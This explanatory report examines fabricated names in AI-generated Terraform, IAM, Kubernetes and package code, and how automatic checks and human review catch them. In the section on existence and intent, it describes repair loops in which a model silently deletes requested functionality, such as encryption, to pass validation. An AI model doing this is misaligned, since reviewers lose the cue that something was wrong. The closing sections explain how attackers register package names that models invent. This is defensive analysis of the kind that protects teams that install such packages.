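# Can human review of AI-generated infrastructure code catch fabricated interfaces and features?

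## Infrastructure code, fabricated interfaces and where people review them

Infrastructure code is text that declares cloud resources, such as servers, networks, storage and permissions, along with their settings. A tool reads the text and creates the resources. Engineers can also create them in a web console or by running commands one at a time, but text files let a team keep a history of changes, build the same setup again, and review a change before making it. HashiCorp's Terraform is one of the main tools, and Amazon's CloudFormation and Microsoft's Azure Resource Manager do similar work.

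AI models can write infrastructure code from a plain-English request, but some of that code refers to things that do not exist, such as a setting that no cloud service has or a permission with a plausible but wrong name. To catch these errors, teams run automatic checks, and then a person usually reads and approves the change. It is hard to say how much the person adds, partly because nobody seems to have planted nonexistent interfaces in infrastructure code and counted how many reviewers notice. Any answer has to rely on related evidence, and it depends heavily on what reaches the reviewer.

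### The parts of a Terraform file

The lines below turn on versioning for a storage bucket in AWS, Amazon's cloud, so the bucket keeps the old copy of a file when someone overwrites it.

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "logs" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.logs.id

  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

HashiCorp's *Terraform Language Documentation* calls the whole thing a block, a container for settings, and `versioning_configuration` opens a smaller block inside it. `bucket` and `status` are arguments, each of which assigns a value to a name. `aws_s3_bucket_versioning` is the resource type, and `logs` is a label the author chose. `aws_s3_bucket.logs.id` is a reference that fetches the identifier of a bucket declared in another block. Terraform uses this reference to determine that the bucket has to come first.

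The remaining part is the provider, the plug-in through which Terraform communicates with a particular cloud. It appears here only as the prefix `aws_`. HashiCorp's *Resource Blocks* explains that, by convention, a resource type's name starts with the name of its provider. The provider's developer determines which arguments a resource accepts, according to HashiCorp's *resource block reference*. The provider schema is the machine-readable list of what a provider accepts.

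Whether `versioning_configuration` is a real name depends on the schema of one release of one plug-in. Terraform's grammar would allow almost any word there. The author can choose any name in place of `logs`. A reader who does not already know the schema has little to help them distinguish names that must match it exactly from names that somebody chose freely.

### The path of a change

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make the logs bucket keep old copies of its files. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes over many steps.

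1. The engineer writes the request. It may be the fullest record of what anyone wanted, and people further down the line may never see it.
2. The agent edits the files. The engineer can watch the edits go by, or wait for the finished result.
3. Automatic checks run. One of them, which HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes, examines argument names and value types without contacting the cloud. If a check fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. A person could look here, but the loop does not need one.
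4. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before the team merges it into the shared files. A reviewer reads the changed lines and the description, which the agent may also have written.
5. Terraform computes a plan, the list of what it would create, alter or destroy. The reviewer can read it beside the code.
6. After the merge Terraform computes the plan again, because the files or the live systems may have moved on since the review. The workflow then stops at an approval gate, a point where nothing more happens until a person permits it.
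7. Terraform applies the plan and changes the real systems. Someone can watch the log, though by then they are watching it happen.

Apart from the agent, this is close to the team routine in HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview*, which recommends human review both at the pull request and at the final plan. Teams can review less than this. HashiCorp's hosted service adds a status line to the pull request showing whether the plan contains any changes, and HashiCorp considers that enough to approve certain types of change. Teams can also turn on an auto-apply setting, which applies every error-free plan automatically and removes the gate in step 6.

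Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, built a loop for CloudFormation that checks the format, then the schema, then tries a real deployment. Each error goes back to the model until the template passes or the attempts run out. The system in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) has a similar repair step for Terraform, with a standing instruction for the model to add missing arguments, fix invalid references and "drop unsupported/hallucinated ones".

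Where a loop like this works, the reviewer sees only fabrications that passed every automatic check, in files that are otherwise clean.

### Five kinds of fabrication

A fabrication is a reference, in generated code or in its description, to an interface, setting, package or feature that does not exist. Researchers more often use the term "hallucination", which tends to have a broader meaning. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to code that ignores the request, such as a bubble sort for a user who wanted a merge sort. That is not a fabrication here, because bubble sort exists. A reference does count as a fabrication if the thing it names does not exist in the version in use. One of the review's examples is a function that the machine-learning library PyTorch has only from version 2.0 onwards.

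| Kind | Example | What is really there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema element | `enable_versioning = true` inside `aws_s3_bucket` | No such argument |
| Package or module | `source = "acme/log-bucket/aws"`, an invented address | Nothing, if nobody has published a module there |
| Value inside free text | The permission `s3:ListObjects` in an access policy | `s3:ListBucket` |
| Command or option | `terraform apply -dry-run` | `terraform plan` does this job |
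| Claimed capability | A comment that `prevent_destroy` makes a bucket impossible to delete | A narrower safeguard |

Many of the invented schema elements may come from public Terraform code. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, point out that this code is full of names that developers made up for their own modules and variables. They suggest that models carry these names over into places where only the provider's own names work. `enable_versioning` is the kind of name a module author would give a variable. For packages, Gao and colleagues describe "dependency hallucination", in which the model assumes a dependency that is incompatible or missing.

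An AWS access policy is a separate document that Terraform can carry as one long string, so the permission names inside it are not arguments in Terraform's schema. These names are also easy to guess wrongly. According to AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*, the operation CreateBucket needs the permission `s3:CreateBucket` and DeleteBucket needs `s3:DeleteBucket`, but ListObjects needs `s3:ListBucket`. Someone following the pattern would write `s3:ListObjects`. One AWS user's policy included it in the forum thread *s3 access denied when copying or listing contents from s3 bucket*, and someone replied that no such action exists. Gebala's *Debugging AWS IAM and Privilege Escalation Using Multi-Model AI* reports a model making the same kind of mistake, writing `s3:ListAllBuckets` instead of `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`, though this is a practitioner's blog post and so fairly weak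 evidence.

A wrong permission name can also remain in a policy for a long time. AWS's *IAM policy validation check reference* states that some of Amazon's own ready-made policies contain action names that do not exist, and that these names have no effect on the permissions granted. If the wrong name is in a statement that allows an action, a permission is missing, and somebody eventually notices the resulting error. A wrong name in a statement that forbids an action would be worse, because the intended action would not be blocked and no error would reveal the mistake.

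Invented options can fail just as silently. Terraform immediately rejects an unknown command-line flag, but software that reads server configuration files often doesn't reject unknown options. *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (2025) tested models on `pwquality.conf`, which holds password rules on Linux machines. Some models invented parameters, and those lines had no effect. Someone reading the file could easily believe that a password rule was in force when it was not.

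The last kind uses only correct names. `prevent_destroy` is a real setting that makes Terraform refuse to destroy a resource, but HashiCorp warns that the protection ends if someone removes the resource's block from the file. A comment that attributes stronger protection to the setting describes a feature Terraform does not have, and Terraform will not report the error because it ignores comments.

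### Errors that look similar

Some of the names that Terraform rejected had once been valid. Nekrasov and colleagues tried to separate these from pure inventions by searching the AWS provider's changelog, from June 2017 to April 2025, for each rejected argument, block and resource type. They counted a name as outdated if an entry recorded it as deprecated, and otherwise as hallucinated. They classified the great majority as hallucinated. The difference matters to a reviewer because a deprecated name keeps working until a major release removes it, and someone who learned the older version may still remember the name as correct after its removal.

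Other names are real but in the wrong place. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open coding models put `versioning_configuration` directly inside `aws_s3_bucket`, and classifies this as syntax that version 4 of the provider removed. But the block is current, as the example above shows, and belongs to a separate resource type, so the error looks at least as much like misplacement.

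The changelog method also has trouble with such cases. One of the rejected arguments that Nekrasov and colleagues print is `set_identifier`, in a resource for Amazon's domain-name service. A forum post, *Not able to create the route53 weighted record same as aws console*, uses the same argument in the same resource type, in a configuration that Terraform accepted. The model may have nested the argument one level too deep, but this is a guess because the error message does not show the surrounding lines. The method classifies rejected arguments only as deprecated or never documented, so it could count a misplaced real name as a hallucination.

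A model can also choose a real feature that does not suit the purpose. Asked for a serverless cluster of Amazon's MSK messaging service, the model in the same study declared an `aws_msk_cluster` instead of an `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. The request also specified three broker nodes, which belong to the ordinary kind of cluster, and this makes the error more understandable. Both resource types exist, so a reviewer who checked only whether each name in the file was real would find nothing wrong.

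### Why infrastructure code is different

A programmer who doubts a line of application code can usually run it and test whether the result is correct. Terraform's language is declarative, so the file describes a goal and leaves the steps to the tool. Fully running it means applying it, which costs money and changes real systems, so tests for infrastructure code are often limited.

The usual workaround is an emulator. When Nekrasov and colleagues reworked IaC-Eval, a benchmark of Terraform tasks, they moved it from AWS to LocalStack, which imitates AWS on a local machine. They did this partly because constant traffic with the real service risked creating resources by accident. LocalStack covers most, but not all, AWS services.

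Infrastructure code can also go out of date. IaC-Eval came with Terraform scripts meant to show a correct answer to each task, but when the same researchers ran them, only 59% produced a successful plan. Some of the failures came from syntax errors and references to missing files, but the researchers also had to repair deprecated resource configurations. An application that pins its library versions can be left alone for a long time. A Terraform file can pin its provider version too, but it still depends on a cloud service that another company owns and keeps changing.

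A failed apply affects live systems. Terraform has no built-in rollback, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a failed deployment can leave resources half created until someone cleans up by hand. A fabrication that only the cloud service would reject may therefore go unnoticed until partway through a deployment, when part of the new setup is already in place.

### Existence and intent

A reviewer can ask two questions about the versioning example. The first is an existence check: whether `versioning_configuration` is a real name in the provider version that this project uses. The reviewer can check the documentation, the schema or the live service, which is lookup, or notice from memory alone that a name is wrong, which is recognition. The second is an intent check: whether anybody wanted versioning on this bucket, which can't be found in a schema.

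Infrastructure code can use only real names and still grant the wrong permissions. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), a model asked to let developers read project files might open everything matching `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. That policy is well formed but too broad. *TerraProbe* (2026) examines AI repairs to Terraform files that satisfied every automatic check but left the permissions as loose as before, or looser. In nine of them, the policy still covered every resource in the account. Looking up names would not have caught any of these errors, but a reviewer who understood the permissions might have.

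Repairing an existence failure can create an intent failure. The system in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* instructs its model to "favor a plan-clean configuration over completeness", and its repair step drops attributes that do not exist. Suppose the user wanted encryption and the model invented an argument to provide it. The check fails, the model deletes the line, and the next check passes. Every name in the file is now real, but the encryption is missing, and a reviewer can no longer see the odd-looking argument that might have prompted a closer look.

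HashiCorp asks people reviewing a plan to judge whether it achieves what the author intended and to weigh the risk of making the change now. People are well suited to these checks because they know what the team wanted or can ask. The process more or less depends on the names in the code being real by then. That is a reasonable assumption for arguments and resource types, but a poor one for a permission inside a string or a feature promised in a comment. Reviewers then have to check whether the permission or feature exists, although they were asked to check something else. Unless they look it up, they are relying on their memory of a vocabulary that changes with every release.

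## How often models fabricate infrastructure interfaces

Researchers have counted invented software packages for many models, but they have counted invented Terraform names in detail for only one, which is now old. For newer models, the published figures on infrastructure code mostly show how many files failed a check, and a file can fail for reasons other than an invented name.

### The count for GPT-4o

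For a detailed count, Nekrasov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one Terraform script for each of the 458 tasks in their reworked version of IaC-Eval, with no documentation to consult. Terraform's own checks rejected 288 of the scripts (63%). The rejected scripts contained 774 errors in all, with a median of two per script and a maximum of 17.

| Error | Count | Classed as never having existed |
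| --- | --- | --- |
| Argument that Terraform does not accept | 326 | 309 |
| Block that Terraform does not accept | 104 | 102 |
| Resource type that does not exist | 44 | 44 |
| Required argument missing | 140 | – |
| Required block missing | 64 | – |
| All other errors | 96 | – |
| Total | 774 | 455 |

By this count, 455 of the 774 errors, or 59%, were invented names. That averages almost exactly one per script the model wrote, but all of them were in the 288 rejected scripts. The total counts each invented name separately, so a script with a dozen invented arguments adds twelve to it.

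Another 19 rejected names had once been valid. If the provider removed them before the version in use, they are fabrications too, which would bring the share to 61%. In most of the remaining errors, the model left out something the provider requires.

### How many of the names were really invented

The figure of 455 is probably too high. The changelog method counts a rejected name as invented unless a changelog entry lists it as deprecated, so the total can include real names used in the wrong place. `set_identifier` may be one of these.

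Under the rule as the paper prints it, an argument would also count as an invention if its changelog entry uses the word "removed", or if the changelog mentions it only when announcing it as new. Terraform's error message does not help to separate these cases, because Terraform reports only that the argument "is not expected here", whether the name is invented or merely in the wrong place.

The 44 resource types are the most certain part of the count. A resource type isn't nested inside another block, so one that Terraform rejects almost certainly does not exist in that version, whereas a rejected argument may be a real name in the wrong block. If only those 44 were invented, they would make up 6% of the errors. If half of the 411 arguments and blocks were real names in the wrong place, the invented share would be about a third. Looking up each name in the provider schema would narrow this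 wide range. Nekrasov and colleagues had already extracted schemas for a later part of their study, so the check would have taken fairly little work.

Terraform rejects the file whether a name is invented or is real but in the wrong block. A reviewer working from memory is likely to find the misplaced real name harder to spot, because it looks familiar.

### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and later models make far fewer errors of this type. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 186 tasks from an updated IaC-Eval. GPT-4o failed Terraform's validation step on 76 tasks (41%), and GPT-5.4 failed it on 28 (15%).

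*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* reports similar results. Each model wrote 510 configurations: five attempts at each of six prompt versions for 17 tasks. Validation passed for 85% of GPT-5.4's configurations, 80% of Claude Opus 4's (the listed endpoint is Opus 4.5) and 79% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The rates for four self-hosted open models ranged from 21% to 78%.

Validation should reject any file that contains an invented argument, block or resource type, so the share of files with one should be no higher than the failure rate. For GPT-5.4 on common AWS tasks, about 15% of first drafts failed, and the share with invented elements is probably well below that. In the security benchmark, code from GPT-5.4 and Claude usually failed because it referred to a resource that the file never declared. For example, a file might encrypt a bucket with `aws_kms_key.logs` but contain no block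 that creates the key. Every resource type and argument in such a file can be real, so this error is closer to an omission than to a fabrication. Gemini's failures came mainly from outdated or misplaced syntax.

But the 17 tasks may make the models look more reliable than they are. They all concern storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks, which are among the most familiar parts of AWS, and models are likely to do worse on obscure services. The researchers also kept only tasks that six language models had all rated relevant to security, and they acknowledge that this may favour patterns common in training data.

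*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) reports much lower pass rates. Shaw gave each of 12 model configurations 100 infrastructure coding tasks in Terraform, CloudFormation, Azure's format and the format of Kubernetes, a system for running applications in containers. Code from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other large models passed schema validation only 27% to 35% of the time. Shaw attributes the low rates to the harder tasks. Forty of the 100 require whole architectures, and the files that models wrote for them declare about 50 resources on average.

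File size matters a great deal because one bad name makes the whole file invalid. If a model got each resource right 98% of the time, and errors were independent, it would write a valid three-resource file 94% of the time but a valid fifty-resource file only 36% of the time. Percentages of valid files from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the files are of similar size.

Still, size can't explain all of Shaw's result. Even if all 40 large files had failed, a 35% pass rate would mean that 25 of the 60 small ones, which average about three resources each, failed too. GPT-4o also appears to score in the same narrow band as its successors, although Jouini found a large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. When models of such different ability score alike, something in the test set-up may be causing many of the failures, so Shaw's figures are a poor guide to how often models invent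 names.

Giving models existing code to work from doesn't remove the problem either. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 editing tasks in the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets engineers declare AWS resources in an ordinary programming language and converts the result to CloudFormation. For each task, the models received the existing project, about ten files on average, and the requested change. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of the tasks at the first attempt. Syntax errors made up 40% to 85% of all errors, depending on the model. They came mainly from incorrect use of properties, the CDK's equivalent of arguments, a category that includes both invented properties and real ones used wrongly.

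*SWE-InfraBench* appeared in June 2026, but it tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the 34% describes older models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also have successors now, and current rates are probably lower than theirs. Only two of these studies quantify invented names in Terraform, and neither tests a current model. Nekrasov and colleagues counted them for GPT-4o. Jouini blames invented properties for 27 of the 69 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, still failed after several repair attempts.

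The Terraform counts also cover only code that Terraform rejected, so they leave out errors it cannot detect, such as a wrong permission name inside an access policy or a comment describing a feature the tool lacks. A model could improve on all of these benchmarks and still invent as many permission names as before.

### Invented packages

Fabricated package names are easier to count because researchers can check whether each name exists in a public registry. A package is reusable code that programmers install by name from a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

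In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured a baseline for how often models name software packages that do not exist. They used 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

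*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Churilov later checked the package names against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if it had not existed when the model wrote it. Invented names ranged from 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package. Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript.

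The best rate barely moved in two years, while failures on Terraform tasks fell sharply. The comparison isn't quite fair, since two of Churilov's five models were small and cheap, and he ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, where it declined or returned no usable code on almost a third of the prompts. But the prompts had been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. The best open models have clearly gained on the commercial ones. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, had a rate of 4.8%, in line with the commercial models.

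Most invented package names are rare, but a few recur often in models from different companies, and an attacker can register a name that models keep suggesting. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct names invented by the 2024 models were each produced by only one model. Churilov found that five models invented 2,282 distinct names between them, and that all five produced the same 104. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but, based on Churilov's counts for each model, account for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages.

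Researchers can mistake real packages for invented ones, much as the changelog method can with arguments. A Python package is often installed under one name and loaded under another. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, give the example of `opencv-python`, which a program loads as `cv2`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such names as inventions, and 26 names on the original list of shared inventions were correct code. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Python's built-in modules cause a similar problem. Failing to exclude them would have raised the average rate in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) from 24.7% to 32.3%.

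That 24.7% is an average over eight models, including some very small ones, and the rate can vary greatly between models. Nearly half of the packages named by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not exist. The rate also depends on the request. Raj and Sahu tested coding models that run on a local machine and found invented packages in 0 to 10% of routine cases, but in 40 to 73% of cases with prompts designed to elicit them. A team that runs a small model locally, perhaps to keep its code private, shouldn't rely on rates measured for the large commercial models.

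The programming language Rust may be an exception. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 tasks and found that they fabricated crates (Rust packages) at similar rates across model families and sizes.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the packages that infrastructure code uses. A module's address in Terraform's public registry consists of its owner, its name and a provider, as in `acme/log-bucket/aws`. Even a model that correctly describes what a module does can get the owner wrong, so the fabrication rate might be higher than for Python packages, but this is a guess. Shaw's collection includes 120 generated Kubernetes files, but the pass rates combine all four formats, so they provide little evidence about Kubernetes in particular.

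### Why models invent names

Nekrasov and colleagues suggest several causes for GPT-4o's errors, though they did not test most of them. One is that many provider settings seldom appear in public code. Models learn Terraform largely from published examples, so they have little to learn from when few people use a setting.

There is good evidence from a related task, calling cloud functions from Python. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that each require one call to an AWS or Azure function. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a very large collection of public code, and checked whether the model's call matched the function's real definition. GPT-4o's calls were valid 94% of the time for functions that appear more than 100 times, 79% for those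 that appear 11 to 100 times, and 39% for those that appear ten times or fewer. In 53% of its failures on the rarest functions, or about a third of all its attempts at them, GPT-4o called a function that does not exist.

The other 11 models showed the same decline. All of them are now superseded, so the exact rates are out of date, but newer models probably show the decline too. Rare functions are often also new, so training cutoffs may explain part of it. Either way, the models seem to lack knowledge of the functions, because one small model's share of valid calls rose from 42% to 87% when the prompt supplied the correct function's name and arguments.

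If Terraform follows the same pattern, fabrications will cluster in rarely used services. Reviewers are also less likely to know those services well enough to recognise a false name.

Outdated knowledge appears to explain few of GPT-4o's errors, but it could matter more for other models. Only 19 of the 474 unrecognised names in GPT-4o's scripts matched a deprecation, and Nekrasov and colleagues traced just two of the omissions to a change in what the provider requires. However, the timing made the test easy. The AWS provider removes old names only in major releases, and the latest of those came out in May 2023, five months before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model had a chance to learn about every removal. A model whose training data ends just before a major release could do much worse. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, which mostly used a later major version of the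 provider, attributes many of the failures by Gemini and two open models to old syntax.

Models may pick up local names from other people's modules. This is plausible for names such as `enable_versioning`, but untested. A reasonable first test would be to search public modules for the 309 rejected arguments. If most of them appeared as variable names, the explanation would look strong.

Models also seem to build names by analogy. Nekrasov and colleagues think that a model may learn a setting from one resource type and apply it to others that lack it. Models make similar mistakes with package names. Programmers using Ember, a JavaScript framework, load some of its code under names such as `@ember/service`. Models mistake these names for installable packages, but Ember ships that code inside its main package. In Rust, models can mistake a part of the standard library for a separate package.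 Of the 104 package names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 differ from the name of a real package by one character.

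## What automatic checks catch and what gets past them

An automatic check can catch an invented name only by comparing it with a record of real names. Terraform makes several such comparisons before it changes anything, and the cloud service makes more during the apply step. But some parts of a file pass through both stages without being compared with any record.

### From parsing to the provider schema

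Terraform first parses the file, checking it against the grammar of Terraform's language. This catches a missing bracket but not an invented name. Few generated files fail at this stage. Only 12 of the 774 errors that Nekrasov and colleagues found in GPT-4o's scripts were syntax errors.

The next command, `terraform init`, fetches the providers and modules that the file names. It looks up each address and stops if nothing is there, so it catches an invented module, provider or version number. It doesn't check whether the module does what its name suggests, or whether its publisher is trustworthy.

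`terraform validate` then compares the file with the provider schema. It rejects every resource type, argument and block that the schema lacks, which catches most fabrications in Terraform code. Of the 774 errors, 731 concerned the schema and 31 appeared only when Terraform tried to run the code, mostly because of missing files. The count of 31 is probably low partly because a script that fails early never reaches the later problems.

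An agent can check whether a name is real without waiting for an error. HashiCorp's *terraform providers schema command* describes how to print the whole schema, including nested blocks, in a form that a program can search.

Validation is much weaker at checking values. The schema may require only that a machine's size be text, in which case any text passes. Providers list the permitted values for some arguments but not others. The versioning example has such a list, so `status = "On"` would fail because the real value is `"Enabled"`. Validation does not contact the cloud, so it cannot confirm that a machine image with a given identifier exists, according to training notes from KodeKloud, a company that teaches cloud tools.

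Providers usually flag a deprecated name with a validation warning, and HashiCorp notes that a configuration with warnings is still valid. An agent that checks only whether the file passed will therefore keep a name that the next major release may remove.

### Plan, policy rules and apply

`terraform plan` repeats the validation check, then fills in the variables and compares the file with the live systems. A file can also include lookups, such as one for the identifier of one of Amazon's ready-made access policies. If no such policy exists, the lookup fails and so does the plan. But Terraform doesn't submit new resources to the cloud during planning, so an invented value in one of them will usually pass.

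Most failures at the planning step don't involve fabrication. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, 413 configurations passed validation but failed to produce a plan. In 346 of them, the model had declared a variable without a default, and the test supplied no value for it. A real team would normally supply one.

Policy rules check the plan against an organisation's own requirements, such as encryption on every bucket. Many teams write these rules for a program called Open Policy Agent, and scanners such as Checkov and Trivy come with a ready-made set. The rules generally don't look for invented names, but they can catch problems that invented names lead to. If a model has deleted an invented encryption argument to get the file through validation, a rule that requires encryption would still stop the file, but only if someone has written that rule.

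Ready-made rules also flag a lot of code that isn't wrong. Checkov's two most common findings in the same benchmark were buckets without event notifications and buckets without copies in a second region, but many buckets don't need either.

At the apply step, the cloud service checks each request against what it currently offers and rejects a machine size or image that does not exist. But it checks only the parts it has to interpret immediately. It may store a script or a label as plain text for another program to use later.

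### How many files fail at each stage

Jouini, whose July 2026 study supplied some of the validation figures above, counted failures separately at three of these stages. Each of the 186 tasks produced one file, which went through validation, then plan, then Open Policy Agent rules written for that task. A rejected file was counted as a failure at the first stage that rejected it.

| Model and method | Failed validation | Failed plan | Failed policy rules | Passed all three |
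| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, no tools | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, no tools | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4, no tools | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |
| GPT-4o, with documentation tools | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 |
| GPT-4o, with documentation tools and error feedback | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 |

GPT-5.4 got the provider's names right much more often than GPT-4o and failed validation far less often. More of its files therefore reached the policy check, 144 compared with 95, and more of them failed it, 28 compared with 18. The failure rate was about 19% for both models, so GPT-5.4 was no better or worse at following the policy rules.

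Error feedback had a similar effect. GPT-4o could already search the provider's documentation here, so it started from 27 validation failures instead of 76. Jouini then returned the error messages to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. Validation failures fell from 27 to 8 and plan failures from 19 to 7, while policy failures rose from 9 to 14. Again, more files had reached the policy rules, 171 instead of 140. Jouini calls this "failure promotion".

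The 14 policy failures are poor evidence that the model built the wrong thing, though. Eleven disappeared when Jouini showed GPT-4o the rules, which required particular labels, such as a bucket called `example`, that the request hadn't mentioned. Jouini traces the other three to faults in the benchmark, including rules that contradict themselves. The seven remaining plan failures also came from the test set-up, because their tasks needed a zip file that was missing. So the study is good evidence that fixing one kind of error lets more code reach the next check, but it tells us little about how much of that code is bad.

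After feedback, very few invented names remained in GPT-4o's code. Jouini attributed two of the 29 tasks that still failed (7%) to an invented property. Feedback worked much less well on the small Qwen model's invented names. Jouini's explanation is that Terraform's error message identifies the bad name but doesn't give the right one, so a model that never learned the real name can only guess again. Perhaps for the same reason, extra attempts soon stopped helping. GPT-4o passed 83% of its tasks within two attempts and failed nearly all the others on all four.

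Jouini did not apply any of the configurations, and none of the three stages compares permission names with AWS's list. This matters most for IAM, the AWS service that controls permissions. Even with feedback, GPT-4o passed only 56% of the 25 IAM tasks, its lowest score for any service in Jouini's breakdown, and some of the policies that passed could still contain nonexistent permissions.

### Text that Terraform passes on unchecked

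A surviving fabrication is one that passes every automatic check run before a person sees the change. Which fabrications survive depends on the checks a team has enabled. With only Terraform's standard steps, they tend to be in text that Terraform sends to another system.

AWS's *New Features for IAM Policy Summaries*, a 2017 blog post, describes a developer who writes `s3:ListBuckets` in a policy instead of the real permission, `s3:ListBucket`. AWS saves the policy without reporting an error, and the developer learns of the mistake from "Access denied" messages during testing. S3 does reject a policy attached directly to a bucket if it contains an unknown action.

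AWS's Access Analyzer compares the names in a policy with the real ones. AWS documents an "Invalid action" error that sometimes comes with a suggested correction. The check runs automatically when someone edits a policy in the web console. Terraform doesn't go through the console, so a team that manages permissions as code has to add the check itself, for example by running `aws accessanalyzer validate-policy` in an automated pipeline. Parliament, a free tool from security researchers at Duo Labs, does a similar check.

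The policy summary in the AWS console flags unrecognised actions, but it can still include a resource or condition that does not exist. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM policies* warns of this and recommends testing every policy in a simulator.

**Kubernetes fields and annotations.** Kubernetes has its own schema, and a setting determines how the server handles unknown fields. In strict mode, it rejects the request. In warning mode, it accepts the request but drops the field and returns a warning. A third mode drops the field silently. The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, uses strict mode by default, but other programs get warning mode unless they specify another. An agent that deploys through one of those programs can easily leave the warning unread in a log.

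Strict mode doesn't catch invented annotations, which are free-form notes attached to a resource. Kubernetes checks that an annotation's name has the right format and then stores it, and other programs act on the ones they recognise. For example, the NGINX ingress controller, which routes web traffic, uses an annotation ending in `force-ssl-redirect` to force encrypted connections. If a model wrote `force-https` instead, Kubernetes would accept it, the controller would ignore it, and visitors might go on using unencrypted connections. A team could catch this with a policy rule that lists the annotations its controller supports, but it would have to write the list and keep it up to date.

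**Unused Helm values.** Helm is a packaging tool for Kubernetes. Its packages, called charts, contain templates, which Helm fills in with values from a file the user supplies. Helm normally ignores any value that no template uses. If the chart's author includes a schema that explicitly forbids unlisted values, Helm rejects a file that contains one. A schema that only describes the known values still lets invented ones through.

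Terraform can pass a new server a startup script to run when it first boots. Terraform and AWS treat the script as one long string, so they don't catch a command that uses an option that doesn't exist. The command fails inside the server, usually after AWS has reported the server as running, and the error goes into a log file on that machine. Many scripts then continue to the next line. A shell checker such as ShellCheck will find syntax errors but doesn't check the options of every program the script might call. The dependable test is to boot a trial machine with the script set to stop at the first error, and check that the service started.

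**Claims in comments and descriptions.** No tool in the usual sequence compares comments with what the code does. *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking ChatGPT and Claude for random passwords to use in cloud code. The models wrote out strings that only looked random. Terraform would accept such a password, even though a comment describing it as randomly generated would be false. A scanner for hard-coded secrets might flag the password because it is written into the code, but no equivalent scanner exists for the earlier claim about `prevent_destroy`. Someone would have to test that claim, for instance by removing the resource's block from the code and applying the change in a trial account.

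### False packages that somebody has registered

A check against a package registry has a different weakness, because an attacker can change the result. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker asks a model for code, notes a package name that doesn't exist, and publishes malicious software under that name in a public registry, where uploads are anonymous and get little scrutiny. Another user later asks the model a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package.

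The attack depends on models repeating the names they invent, which the models in this study often did. When the researchers entered the same prompt ten more times, about 45% of the invented names came back every time, and about 60% came back at least once. Current models may repeat names at different rates, but all five of the newer models in Churilov's study invented some of the same names, which suggests that attackers still have predictable targets.

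Once the attacker has registered the name, an existence check passes. The name is no longer a fabrication, but the package isn't what the model described. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also write convincing documentation and set up a plausible code repository, so looking up the package may not help a careful reviewer much either.

In the same research, some models identified the package names they had invented with about 80% accuracy when asked to re-examine them. This check doesn't depend on the registry, so it can presumably still flag an invented name after someone registers a malicious package under it. But 80% accuracy leaves many errors, and a model trained after the registration might have learned the malicious package as a real one.

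Spracklen and colleagues recommend fixing each dependency to a known hash, or fingerprint, and requiring a person to verify any new package. The hash protects against later tampering, but not against a first version that was already malicious. Stopping this attack therefore depends on the person's check, or on an internal registry that contains only packages someone has approved.

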